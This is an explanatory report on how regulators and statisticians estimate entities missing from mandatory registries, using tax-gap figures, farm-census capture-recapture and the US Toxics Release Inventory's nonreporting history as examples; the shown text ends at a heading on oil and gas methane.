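# Missing Entities and False Filings in Mandatory Registries

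## Nonfiling, misreporting and how missing entities are counted

A mandatory registry is an official record that the law requires certain people, companies or facilities to enter. Factories report the toxic chemicals they release, companies name the people who own them, and operators of large data centres in the European Union report their sites' energy use. Governments use these records to write policy and choose whom to inspect, and the public uses them to learn things that owners and operators might prefer to keep quiet. The records are useful only to the extent that they are complete and accurate, and entities can undermine them by failing to file or by filing false information.

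It is not obvious whether nonfiling or misreporting does more harm. The same question would arise under any rule requiring states or companies to declare the sites where they train and run AI systems. Whether an undeclared site is worse than a false statement about a known one depends on how much the undeclared site holds and whether anyone could find it. Statisticians, tax officials and environmental regulators have worked on both questions in their own fields for decades.

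### Who is missing, and why

Suppose a city requires every landlord to register and to list each flat with its rent. One landlord with four flats never registers. This is *nonfiling*, the failure of an entity to register or report at all when the law requires it. His neighbour registers but lists a rent of 700 for a flat that brings in 1,100. This is *misreporting*, which covers any filing that is false or materially incomplete, by intent or by mistake. A woman across the road lets a spare room in her own home, which is a *lawful exemption* because the city's rules leave out lodgers. The spare room and the four flats are both missing from the registry, so telling them apart requires knowing the rules and having some outside knowledge of who lets what.

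Official statisticians make much the same distinctions when they estimate how much of an economy is missing from their data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2251* (2025), which sets out how member states should make their national income figures complete, distinguishes between businesses absent from the files, figures that businesses falsify or leave incomplete, and activity that nobody had to report. An exemption may come from a size threshold, a rule that exempts a whole group, or a law that allows a partial return. The regulation's annex also covers businesses that register properly but are left out of the statistics because the statistical office uses an outdated register or has the wrong size code for them. Since whoever keeps the list can cause such omissions, a gap in a registry is not by itself evidence of evasion.

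Some cases, such as late registration, fall between the categories. A landlord who registers in June, after a March deadline, is a nonfiler in April but not in July, so any rate of nonfiling needs a date. The US tax authority, the IRS, uses a strict definition, counting as nonfiling the tax not paid on time by people who do not file on time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* defines a nonfiler more loosely as a taxpayer who does not file a return despite a legal duty to do so, which leaves the status of late filers open.

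A landlord who files a return but leaves the rent column blank is not a nonfiler. If the rules required the rent, the return is materially incomplete and counts as misreporting. If the column was optional, the blank is a lawful exemption. Blanks do less damage than false numbers because they are visible and statisticians can try to fill them in. *Census of Agriculture Methodology* describes how the US National Agricultural Statistics Service does this for the farm census it runs every five years. The agency uses earlier surveys of the same farm where it has them, and otherwise uses data from a farm of similar type, size and location.

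A landlord who owns five flats and lists four is the hardest case to classify. If the city registers landlords, he has filed an incomplete return, which is misreporting. If each flat needs its own registration, the missing fifth is nonfiling. The same goes for a company that declares four of its five facilities. Under either reading, the fifth is an *undeclared site*, a facility that a declaration or registry should include but does not. Eurostat (2005), the EU's statistical office, acknowledged in its guidelines on this kind of classification that the category of producers who never registered can overlap with that of registered producers who conceal part of their business. The overlap mattered little for its purpose, an accurate national total, because the missing output would be counted under either label. The distinction matters more to an inspector, who can contact the landlord about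 the fifth flat because his name and address are already on file.

### What the reported total leaves out

One line of arithmetic ties the categories together:

true total = reported total + errors of filers + everything at nonfilers + everything lawfully exempt

"Errors of filers" here means the filers' true quantity minus the quantity they reported, so it is positive when they understate and negative when they overstate. Suppose landlords in the city collect 100 million a year, but the registry shows 80 million. Registered landlords have understated their rents by 6 million, unregistered landlords collect 9 million, and exempt lodgers pay 5 million. The *coverage gap*, the difference between what the registry is meant to show and what it does show, is then 15 million. The lodgers' 5 million is legally outside that gap, although a councillor who wanted to know about all rents could reasonably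 object to the exemption. An outside estimate of all rents would come to 100 million, so whoever made it would have to subtract the exempt 5 million before attributing the rest of the shortfall to misreporting or nonfiling.

A net figure can also make filers look more accurate than they are. If half of them overstate by 10 million and the other half understate by 10 million, the errors cancel and the total is right, even though every entry is wrong. Such errors are tolerable for a national statistic, but they make the registry useless to someone who wants to know about a particular building.

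Officials have put more effort into filling in such an equation for tax than for any other area. The IRS projected a gross tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, of $696 billion for 2022. Nonfiling made up $63 billion of it, or 9%. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* puts underreporting at $539 billion, or 77%, which is more than eight times as much as nonfiling. The rest is tax that people reported correctly but didn't pay on time.

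That large margin does not transfer easily to other registries. The nonfiling figure includes only unpaid tax, so people who do not file add little to it if their employers have already withheld and paid their tax. The projections also rest on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to fit 2022. Employers and banks separately report much of people's income to the IRS, while few registries of facilities have anything similar. The reports give the IRS names of people who should have filed, and the Congressional Research Service notes that taxpayers are far more likely to understate income that no third party reports.

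### Thirty per cent of what?

People often describe a registry by the share of entities missing from it. The 1988 nonreporting rate for the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factory pollution, counts factories rather than tonnes. The same share of missing entities can go with almost any share of missing quantity. If two regions each have 100 sites that together emit 1,000 tonnes, and 30 sites in each region never file, both regions are missing 30% of their sites but may be missing very different shares of their emissions.

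| | 70 filers emit | 30 nonfilers emit | Sites missing | Tonnes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with small nonfilers | 970 t | 30 t | 30% | 3% |
| Region with large nonfilers | 400 t | 600 t | 30% | 60% |

The difference comes entirely from the size of the missing sites. If a share *m* of sites is missing, and the average missing site is *r* times as large as the average filer, the missing share of the quantity is *mr* / (*mr* + 1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.3, the missing share is the table's 3% if missing sites are on average about 7% as large as filers, and its 60% if they are 3.5 times as large. Estimating the missing quantity therefore requires some idea of how large the missing entities are, as well as how many there are.

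Missing entities do less harm to a census when they tend to be small, as in the American farm census. NASS put the number of US farms in 2022 at 1,900,487, and 15.7% of that figure is its allowance for farms missing from its mailing list. By its estimate, those farms account for only 3.0% of farmland and 4.2% of farm sales. The average missed farm has roughly 90 acres, compared with about 460 for the average US farm. The share missed falls steeply with farm size, from 29.7% of the estimated number of farms under ten acres to 1.9% of those with 2,000 acres or more.

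Missing entities may not generally be small. NASS gives mundane reasons for a farm's absence from its list: the farm started after the agency drew up the list, was too small to appear in any agricultural source, or had earlier been recorded as not a farm. Farms missed for these reasons tend to be small, but an operator who stays out on purpose may be large, and may well be the one with the most to hide.

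### Looking for an address

When an entity files a false report, an inspector can visit the address on it, read the meter, ask for the invoices and compare what she finds with the form. To estimate errors across all filers, an authority thoroughly checks a random sample of them and scales up the result. This method can't measure nonfiling because the sample comes from the registry itself. An authority could audit every filer, find no errors, and still learn nothing about the entities that never filed. The European Commission therefore asks member states to examine whether tax audits can correct for misreporting, but prescribes a comparison of two counts of workers for production that nobody observed.

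Some nonfilers do have known addresses, though. In 2022 only 61.0% of NASS's census mailing list responded, down from 71.8% in 2017. The agency followed up with the rest by sending more forms, telephoning and, in some cases, sending an interviewer. It also kept a list of 125,697 known large or unusual operations and accounted for every one, since missing even a few could have distorted the totals. This is a sensible way to limit the missing quantity without pursuing every missing entity, but it works only for entities the agency already knows about. Entities that appear on none of the authority's lists are harder to deal with, because finding them requires another source.

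The cheapest way to start looking for nonfilers is *list matching*. An analyst takes a *reference list*, an independent list that should include entities with a duty to file, and links it to the registry by name, address or number. Any entity on the reference list without a match in the registry is a candidate nonfiler. The overseas companies that researchers found in British land records but could not match to the UK's ownership register are examples. NASS matches lists continuously, using lists of seed growers, pesticide applicators, veterinarians and members of producer associations. It treats each new name as a potential farm until staff have confirmed it.

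Treating every unmatched record as a nonfiler is likely to overstate the nonfiling rate. For the 2022 census, NASS compared its mailing list with names and addresses that its interviewers had collected on the ground, and sent forms to 41,273 records that did not match. It analysed 40,775 of them and confirmed 1,913, fewer than one in twenty, as farms missing from the list. A record could fail because the place was not a farm, or because the respondent had already received the ordinary form under a slightly different name. In other registries, an unmatched entity may also turn out to be exempt, dissolved or sold. Careless matching can also understate nonfiling by linking a missing entity to a namesake that did file. Even careful matching cannot find an entity that is also absent from the reference list.

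A field survey avoids that last problem because it samples land instead of relying on paper records. For its June Area Survey, NASS divides all land in the United States except Alaska into areas, groups them by how much of the land is agricultural, and draws a sample of segments. Benecha, Sartore and colleagues, in *Extending the Dual-system Estimation for the Census of Agriculture*, describe segments of about a square mile. Interviewers account for every tract in a segment, so they can reach a farm that has never filled in a form. The 2022 survey covered 14,015 segments.

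The main weakness is that a sample is likely to miss rare things. If five unregistered plants are scattered across a country and a survey covers a random 1% of the land, it has about a 5% chance of including any of them. This matters less for farms, which are common, than for large industrial sites. The interviewer also has to recognise what a site is, which is harder with a windowless building than with a field of maize.

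### Capture–recapture

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many entities are on neither. Ecologists have used the method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose list A has 800 sites, list B has 500, and 400 sites are on both. List A then contains 400 of B's 500 sites, which is 80%. If B's sites are typical in this respect, A contains 80% of all sites, and since A has 800, there must be 1,000 altogether. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the general formula, in which the total is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap:

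N = (800 × 500) / 400 = 1,000

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not on list A | 100 | 100 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The two lists together contain 900 different sites, so an estimated 100 are on neither. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a small-sample version of the formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. With these numbers it gives a total of 999.75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 969 to 1,031.

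This answer may be less precise than it looks because it depends on four assumptions: the lists are independent, the matching is correct, the population is closed, and every site has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

Independence means that being on one list does not change a site's chance of being on the other, an assumption that often fails. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the disease register, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. This positive dependence increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. It seems likely among industrial sites too, because a firm that applies for one required permit tends to apply for others. Dependence can also be negative. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals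 for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) mentions lists where membership of one rules out membership of another, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

Bad matching has an effect that is simple to work out. If spelling differences hide 40 of the 400 true matches, the overlap falls to 360 and the formula gives 1,111. The analyst has conjured up 111 sites out of typing errors. A population that is not closed does something similar: sites that open or shut between the dates of the two lists can appear on only one of them, and the overlap shrinks. (The study of homeless deaths had no trouble on this score, since the dead do not move.)

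The assumption that every site has an equal chance of being listed is the least plausible of the four. Suppose there are 500 large sites, each with a 90% chance of being on either list, and 500 small ones with a 30% chance, and the lists are independent within each group. Each list will have about 450 large sites and 150 small ones, or 600 in all. About 405 large sites and 45 small ones will be on both lists, or 450 in all. The formula gives 600 × 600 / 450 = 800, which misses 200 of the 1,000 sites. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 500 and 500. The researchers who studied homeless deaths did this when the two sources differed by age, sex or region. It works only if the analyst can observe the trait that makes the chances differ, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances where they differ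 can bias the result in arbitrary ways.

If the example of 1,000 sites also included 200 whose operators avoid both lists, the true total would be 1,200. The estimate would still be 1,000, because list A would still have 800 sites, list B 500 and the overlap 400. It would be the same with 2,000 hidden sites, or none. Estimating each group separately does not help, because the hidden sites have no records to assign to a group. The confidence interval does not help either, since its upper limit is about 1,031 and it allows only for chance variation in which sites each list includes.

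The dependence between the lists can be measured by an odds ratio, θ, which is the number of sites on both lists times the number on neither, divided by the product of the numbers on A alone and on B alone. It equals 1 if the lists are independent. With the counts above, the number on neither list is 100θ and the total is 900 + 100θ. The total is therefore 1,000 if θ is 1, and 1,200 if θ is 3, as in the case with the 200 hidden sites. Both values of θ fit the observed counts of 400, 400 and 100 perfectly, so no test on those counts can distinguish between them.

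*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) proves a general limit on estimating how many entities are missing from every list. The proof splits the probability of the data into two parts, one for how the observed entities are spread over the lists and one for the chance of being on no list. The data determine only the first part. To estimate the total, an analyst has to assume a link between the two parts and cannot test it. Models with different links can fit the data identically and give arbitrarily different totals. The researchers advise publishing no estimate when nobody can justify a link from knowledge of the case. This advice is strict but surely right for a population with a motive to hide.

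With a third list, an analyst can check whether the other two are independent among the entities on it, which is why the French review of disease databases recommends at least three sources. The number of entities missing from all three lists must still be estimated, usually by assuming that the association between any two lists is the same for entities on the third list as for entities off it. The estimate is then the number of entities on all three lists, multiplied by each of the three counts for exactly one list and divided by each of the three counts for exactly two. This assumption is weaker than full independence but equally untestable, and an operator who has deliberately kept off two lists will presumably try to keep off the third.

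### The method at work on farms

The farm census is probably close to the best setting for capture–recapture. NASS treats the census as one capture and the June Area Survey as the other. In a slide presentation on the method, Young (2014) reduces it to two assumptions: the census and the survey are independent, and the census captures the same proportion of the surveyed farms as of all farms. NASS has long taken care to keep the census and the survey separate. It also models each farm's chance of capture from the farm's characteristics, instead of assuming that all farms have the same chance.

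The census captures a farm only if it is on the mailing list, it responds, and NASS recognises it as a farm from its answers. Each captured farm is weighted to represent similar farms that were missed. In Benecha and colleagues' version, a farm with an 80% chance of being on the list and a 50% chance of responding if listed has a 40% chance of capture, so it counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 farms. The sum of these weights is the estimated number of farms, and the sum of weight times acreage is the estimated land. In the published 2022 figures, the weights also allow for places that NASS wrongly classified as farms, and NASS keeps every final weight between 1 and 6 so that no single response represents too many farms.

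NASS attributes 44.5% of its published farm count to corrections: 15.7 percentage points for farms absent from the list, 15.4 for farms that did not respond and 13.4 for misclassification. For 2007, when the agency used an older method, Young reports an adjustment of 681,146 farms, about 30% of the published total, with a standard error of only 4,775. A standard error that small relative to the adjustment can hardly include much uncertainty about the underlying assumptions.

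Benecha and colleagues also tested their model on 500 simulated populations and got estimates close to the true numbers. This supports the algebra but doesn't test the model's assumptions, because the researchers built them into the simulation. Every simulated farm had a real chance of appearing on both lists, and the lists were independent after accounting for each farm's characteristics.

The land survey makes them believable for real farms because a farm has to occupy land, the survey covers nearly all land, and few farmers have a reason to disguise a farm as something else. Two lists that both depend on paperwork, such as a tax register and a permit register, could both miss an operator who avoids paperwork.

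### Top-down estimates

The remaining method is a *top-down estimate*, which compares the sum of the declarations with a total inferred from an outside measurement, such as the gas in the air over a region or the number of chips factories have produced. It does not involve finding or counting entities.

The European Commission, for example, prescribes a comparison of two employment counts to find output missing from national income. A household survey or population census shows how many people work, and business records show how many workers the official output figures already cover. Statisticians first bring the two counts to a common definition, for instance by adding workers who commute in from abroad and removing residents who commute out, and convert both to hours or full-time jobs. Suppose the household survey then gives 10 million full-time jobs and the business records give 9.7 million.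 If each of the 300,000 missing jobs yields 60,000 euros of output a year, based on the relevant industries, about 18 billion euros of output is missing from the accounts. Member states must make the comparison at least every five years, starting with the 2025 to 2029 cycle.

The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If the household survey is 1% too high, the true figure is 9.9 million jobs and the gap shrinks by a third. Converting the gap into euros also relies on a guess that undeclared workers produce as much as declared ones.

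The main advantage of the method is that it includes emissions from sites that are on no list. Its weakness is that it gives only a single total, which combines filers' errors with the emissions of nonfilers and lawfully exempt sites, and doesn't show where any of them are. Suppose the 900 sites that appear on list A or list B each declare 10 tonnes, for a total of 9,000, but airborne instruments indicate 12,000. The extra 3,000 tonnes could come from 300 unlisted sites of ordinary size, or equally from the 900 known sites if each emits a third more than it declares. The air measurement alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

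## The US Toxics Release Inventory: factories that never reported

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. The first reports covered 1987. By 1991 auditors had concluded that about a third of the factories required to report were missing from the inventory.

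### Who had to report

Manufacturers had to report if they had ten or more full-time employees and either made, imported or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or used more than 10,000 pounds of one. The list had over 300 chemicals. Peach (1991) described these rules to a Senate subcommittee in *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

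The law exempted mines, oil and gas extraction, farms, industrial dry cleaners and federal facilities from reporting. A plant with nine employees was also exempt, even if it emitted as much as a large one.

The thresholds also made it hard to identify the factories that should have reported, even from a complete list of American factories. A business directory may give a factory's industry and headcount, but usually only the people who run the factory know how much solvent it uses in a year.

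### An estimate from 39 states

Using data from 39 states, GAO estimated that at least 36% of the facilities required to report for 1988 did not. Peach also said that 10,000 or more of about 30,000 facilities had not reported, citing EPA and the states for the 10,000 figure.

These figures roughly fit the number of facilities that reported, which EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) gives as 19,762. If those were 64% of the total, about 30,900 facilities were required to report and 11,100 were missing. If the total was 30,000, 10,238 were missing, or 34%. The agreement is weak evidence because nobody had counted the 30,000. That total was probably the known filers plus an estimate of the rest, in which case the figures were bound to agree.

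Eight months before Peach testified, EPA published its own estimate that "up to one-third" of facilities were not reporting. That would be at most about 9,900 facilities, while GAO's figure was at least 10,000.

The state figures were even less reliable. Many state officials thought the rate in their own state was above 36%, and some put it well over 50%. Peach did not explain how they arrived at these numbers and gave no margin of error, and GAO had to extrapolate to the other eleven states. By March 1990 EPA's regional offices had identified only 403 nonreporters, about 4% of the supposed 10,000, and the rest were inferred. It seems safe to say that thousands of factories were missing, but the second digit of the 36% is unreliable.

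### Where the inspectors went

EPA had issued civil complaints against 209 of the 403 nonreporters it had identified, and had resolved 68 of those complaints. Over roughly the same period, its regional offices had reviewed data quality at only 27 of the more than 19,000 facilities that had reported. EPA seldom checked factories' figures, although it had carried out over 1,330 on-site inspections by October 1990.

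Peach called this preference for finding nonreporters understandable, given how few inspectors EPA had. The report he was presenting, GAO's *Toxic Chemicals* (1991), noted that the preference left the inventory's users with no assurance that its data were any good. GAO recommended a better strategy for finding nonreporters and more checking of filers' submissions. It also asked Congress to give EPA explicit authority to inspect under the 1986 law, since EPA was relying on powers from other environmental laws. According to GAO's follow-up record, EPA issued inspection guidance that included a way of targeting nonreporters, but nobody introduced a bill on inspection authority.

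The 27 reviews found facilities that had left out chemicals and facilities that had overestimated or underestimated their emissions. Some of these errors were innocent. Chemicals often go by trade names, so a factory could use a listed substance without recognising it, and suppliers did not always give accurate information about what their products contained.

Whether EPA had its priorities right depends partly on how concentrated the pollution was. Facilities reported 6.24 billion pounds of releases and transfers for 1988, and just 50 of them accounted for 36% of it, or about 2.2 billion pounds. If those 50 had understated their figures by 10% of what they reported, the error would have been about 225 million pounds. Ten thousand missing factories would have had to average 22,500 pounds each to equal that. It is also much easier to check 50 known facilities than to find 10,000 unknown ones.

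Evidence suggests that the filed figures could be off by this much. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) describes a Virginia factory that cut its reported methanol releases from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a year by changing how it estimated them. An EPA-funded study found that 24% of sampled facilities had changed their estimating method between 1989 and 1990, which appears to have lowered reported releases by a net 27%. EPA's own rules also affected the totals. When it let facilities report ammonium sulfate as ammonia, about 400 million pounds disappeared from the inventory, even though every filer followed the instructions.

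There are still decent reasons to pursue nonreporters even if they emit less. A factory that reports badly has at least told its neighbours that it exists and which chemicals it handles, whereas a nonreporter has told them nothing. A successful visit to a nonreporter may also bring in reports for many years, but a corrected figure may be out of date by the next filing. How strong these reasons are depends on how much less nonreporters emit, which the 1991 estimate did not cover.

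### Ignorance or evasion

Peach said that many of the missing facilities were "unaware of" the requirements or "ignoring" them. In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) tried to separate these two explanations using 1991 data on Minnesota facilities. The reporting rule was still much the same for the year covered by EPA's *Toxic release inventory, (TRI), 1991. Data file*, with the same minimum of ten full-time employees.

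A factory missing from the inventory may have had no duty to report, or it may have broken the law without anyone noticing. Brehm and Hamilton used a modified form of *detection-controlled estimation*, a statistical method for offences that authorities only partly observe. Their model distinguishes between whether the rule covered a factory, whether the factory violated it, and whether the violation was detected.

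The basic idea needs only three probabilities. Let *c* be the chance that the rule covers a factory, *v* the chance that a covered factory fails to report, and *d* the chance that the authorities catch a factory that has failed to report. Here is what they would see among 1,000 factories if *c* is 0.6, *v* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1:

| What the authorities see | Probability | Factories |
|---|---|---|
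| The factory reports | *c*(1 − *v*) | 420 |
| They catch it not reporting | *cvd* | 18 |
| Neither | 1 − *c* + *cv*(1 − *d*) | 562 |

The 562 silent factories consist of 400 with no duty to report and 162 undetected violators. With the 18 that were caught, there are 180 violators in all. If *c* were instead 0.5, *v* 0.16 and *d* 0.225, there would be only 80 violators. The authorities couldn't tell from the counts which case was true, because both produce 420, 18 and 562.

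The analyst then gives each probability its own equation, based on the factory's traits. Industry and headcount, for example, affect whether the rule covers a factory. Distance to the nearest inspector has no effect on coverage but might affect whether a violator is caught. If factories near an inspector are caught more often, and the analyst can assume that they break the rule as often as others do, she can use the difference to estimate the detection rate, and from that the number of undetected violators. This assumption serves the same purpose as the assumption of independent lists in capture–recapture, and it is about as hard to test.

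Brehm and Hamilton then used the equation for violation to compare two explanations, ignorance of the rule and deliberate evasion. Traits that make a firm more likely to have never heard of the rule explained violations better than traits that give it a reason to hide. They also found that violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals.

GAO had similarly reported that many small and medium-sized facilities did not know they had to report. But the Minnesota result covers one state in one year, and it rests on inferring ignorance from the kinds of facilities that break the rule. A small firm may be less likely to know the law, but it may also expect not to be inspected. The model also could not easily distinguish a large operator that had made detection nearly impossible from a factory with no duty to report, so the finding, though good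 evidence about ordinary violators, is rather poor evidence about skilled ones.

If the Minnesota result holds for the country as a whole, the 36% of factories that didn't report accounted for a much smaller share of the pollution. The average filer reported about 316,000 pounds, but the 50 largest pulled that figure up, and the average for the rest was about 203,000. If nonreporters had released as much as those other filers, they would have accounted for about 27% of total pounds. If they had released a tenth as much as the average filer, they would have accounted for about 5%. The Minnesota result suggests a share towards the lower end of this range but doesn't establish an exact number.

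Pounds are a crude measure of harm. Ammonium sulfate, hydrochloric acid and methanol made up about 30% of the 1988 total, while carcinogens made up 8%. A small workshop that releases a carcinogen beside a school adds almost nothing to the national total, but the inventory exists largely to inform people who live near such releases.

### Why most candidates were false alarms

A quarter of a century later, EPA was looking for nonfilers by matching inventory reports against filings under the Risk Management Program, which requires a facility to file an accident plan if it holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical in a single process. The two programs cover many of the same chemicals, so a facility that filed an accident plan for one of them but no inventory report may be a nonfiler.

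The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) describes how this turned out. EPA had compared the two lists for 2011 to 2015 and found that only 4% of candidates were real nonfilers. The review gives no count of candidates or of confirmed nonfilers behind that percentage. Its only counts come from matches in the opposite direction, where officials looked for inventory filers that had wrongly failed to submit an accident plan:

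| Search for missing accident plans | Candidates | Confirmed nonfilers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General's list for four states, 2009 | 39 | 0 |
| EPA regional office for Texas, Arkansas and nearby states, after 2009 | over 250 | 1 |
| All EPA regions, 2016–2017 | 563 | 4 |

The figures in the last row were provisional, because the office responsible for 75 of the 563 candidates had no results yet and five other regions still had open cases. But the hit rate was clearly tiny. The regional office in the second row cleared 172 of its candidates using information it already had, and wrote to the other 78, telling each to explain itself or pay a penalty. All but one of the 78, an ingredients manufacturer in Arkansas, showed that they did not have to submit a plan.

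EPA's emergency-management officials explained why this search produced so many false alarms. Factories report to the inventory the largest amount of a chemical on the whole site, whereas the accident rule counts the amount in one process, so a factory with several separate tanks can exceed the limit in total even if no single process does. The accident rule also excludes many weak solutions that count towards the inventory, such as hydrochloric acid below 37%. Some refineries had submitted a plan under the label "flammable mixture", so the comparison missed the chemical because the plan didn't name it. In other cases the inventory report was wrong because the factory had entered its emissions of a combustion by-product as a chemical stored in a tank.

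EPA is likely to find similar mismatches when it searches for missing inventory reports. For example, a depot with six employees and a large tank of ammonia may have to file an accident plan, but it is too small to have to file an inventory report.

EPA's 4% and GAO's 36% are shares of different groups, so the gap between them doesn't show that nonfiling collapsed. GAO's figure is the share of all facilities required to report that had not. EPA's is the share of candidates that were nonfilers, which depends heavily on how many exempt facilities the reference list contains. Suppose a list has 5,000 names, only 500 of them must report to the inventory, and 180 of those 500 have not. The nonfiling rate is 36%. Matching the list against the inventory produces 4,680 candidates, of which 4,500 are exempt and 180, just under 4%, are nonfilers. If instead 4,500 of the 5,000 must report and only 20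 have not, there are 520 candidates and the hit rate is again just under 4%, but the nonfiling rate is 0.4%.

A firm that has filed an accident plan has dealt with EPA's paperwork before, so it has probably heard of the inventory. If Brehm and Hamilton are right that nonfilers tend to be ignorant of the requirement, the typical nonfiler is likely to be missing from both lists. EPA's own officials said that other sources, such as its national inventory of air emissions, had a better success rate at identifying nonfilers.

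The Inspector General's staff found some evidence that large polluters were reporting. They examined facilities in relevant industries that had water-discharge permits but seemed to have no inventory reports, and picked out those with large discharges of listed chemicals. All of those had in fact filed.

The emergency-management officials complained that checking possible non-filers took inspectors away from known high-risk sites. EPA had faced the same choice in 1991, but this time the agency's staff argued for the known sites. The review led to a simpler remedy. EPA had already changed the inventory's filing software to warn users that they might also owe an accident plan, and it agreed to add a similar warning for firms filing accident plans that they might also have to report to the inventory. Such warnings help firms that don't know the rules, but they reach only firms that are already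 filing something.

### Thirty-eight factories and the one per cent rule

Congress added 172 PFAS to the inventory, starting with reports for 2020. PFAS are industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals" because they persist in the environment. The Environmental Working Group (EWG), a US campaign group, pointed out that only 38 facilities had reported PFAS discharges, compared with a list of almost 30,000 potential dischargers.

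The nonfiling rate would be 99.9% if all 30,000 had been required to file, but EWG blamed a lawful exemption for the missing reports. Congress had set a low reporting threshold of 100 pounds, but EPA's rule let facilities disregard any PFAS that made up less than 1% of a mixture. A factory that used 50,000 pounds of a mixture containing 0.9% of one PFAS could leave that chemical out of its reports, even though it had used 450 pounds of it, more than four times the threshold. If the mixture contained five PFAS at 0.9% each, the factory could leave out all five.

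The exemption may not account for the whole difference. "Potential dischargers" is a loose category, and some of the 30,000 presumably had fewer than ten employees, belonged to an industry outside the inventory or used less than 100 pounds. Others may have broken the law without knowing it, because suppliers were also exempt from telling customers about PFAS below 1%. The figure of 38 therefore reflects both the exemption and an unknown amount of nonfiling.

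Only 61 facilities sent EPA PFAS reports for 2023, when the exemption was still in effect. That exemption and the matching one for suppliers ended with reports for 2024, which were due in July 2025 (EPA, *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI*). National Law Review's *EPA Designation of PFAS as Chemicals of Special Concern* (2024) predicted that thousands of facilities would then have to report PFAS for the first time. A jump into the thousands would support EWG's explanation, while a count that stayed in the dozens would point to the 100-pound threshold, an inflated list of dischargers or real nonfiling.

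Besides exemptions of this sort, the law leaves out many chemicals. The inventory now covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, more than the other countries' registers compared in *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone*. Scientists have detected more than 10,000 chemicals in the environment, though not all of them come from factories.

### Ninety-nine per cent complete

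A later audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020), found that the data behind EPA's yearly summary were 99% complete, but it measured only late reporting. Reports are due on 1 July, and EPA freezes the data in mid-October to write its summary. For 2013 to 2016, reports that arrived after the freeze contained 70.3 million pounds of releases, equal to less than half of one per cent of the total of about 15.2 billion pounds.

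A factory that never files adds nothing to either number. The auditors stated that they did not assess whether facilities had met all their reporting duties or what effect unreported data had.

EPA's reminders also miss factories that have never filed, because those factories aren't on the mailing list. EPA emails facilities before and after the deadline, and contacts those that reported the previous year but not yet this year. From July to the October freeze, 800 to 2,000 facilities a year submitted reports, which accounted for about 5% of all pounds reported. The reminders are good practice for keeping known filers in the system.

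The audit gives some evidence about the size of nonfilers, because a late filer is a nonfiler for a few months and then reports what it had left out. The last column below divides the average number of pounds each late filer reported late by the average for all facilities.

| Year | Facilities with a late report | Share of facilities | Share of pounds | Size relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
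| 2013 | 1,192 | 5.4% | 0.38% | 7% |
| 2014 | 988 | 4.4% | 0.39% | 9% |
| 2015 | 674 | 3.0% | 0.77% | 25% |
| 2016 | 443 | 2.0% | 0.35% | 17% |

If the missing factories of 1988 were this small compared with the filers, a 36% nonreporting rate would mean that about 4% to 13% of pounds were missing. This estimate is rough because some late filers had submitted other reports on time, which makes them look smaller than they were, and all of them eventually filed. The later inventory also covers more chemicals. The estimate is still based on measurement, and it fits what Brehm and Hamilton found in Minnesota.

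The auditors also found a way to spot doubtful filings without visiting factories. Factories that send waste to a public sewage plant report how much of each chemical the plant then releases, using either EPA's standard percentages or their own. Two factories that send the same chemical to the same plant should give the same percentage, but in the 2017 data there were over 800 cases in which they did not. In one case, a factory reported that the plant released 37% of the lead it received and another reported 100%, so at least one of them was wrong. EPA was not checking factories' changes to the standard percentages, and these changes lowered reported releases by about 3.4 million pounds over four years. That is a small share of an inventory of billions of pounds, though it concerns only one line of the form.

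Neither Inspector General review produced a newer figure to replace GAO's 36%, and researchers who use the inventory may assume that the problem is minor. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026), which studies how parent companies' finances relate to emissions at their facilities, calls systematic nonreporting unlikely because reporting is mandatory. Reporting was also mandatory in 1988, however, and some facilities still failed to report. The assumption is safer in this study than elsewhere because the facilities belong to publicly traded companies, which are probably not the small, uninformed firms that tended to be missing in Minnesota.

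## Methane from US oil and gas sites: reported totals against measured emissions

Nobody measured from outside how much the factories missing from the Toxics Release Inventory emitted. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is easier to check because instruments on aircraft and trucks can detect it as it drifts away from a well. Researchers using these instruments have repeatedly found far more methane coming from American oil and gas sites than the official figures show. Most of the sites are known, but it is uncertain how much gas they lose and how much of it their owners had a duty to report.

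### Who has to report

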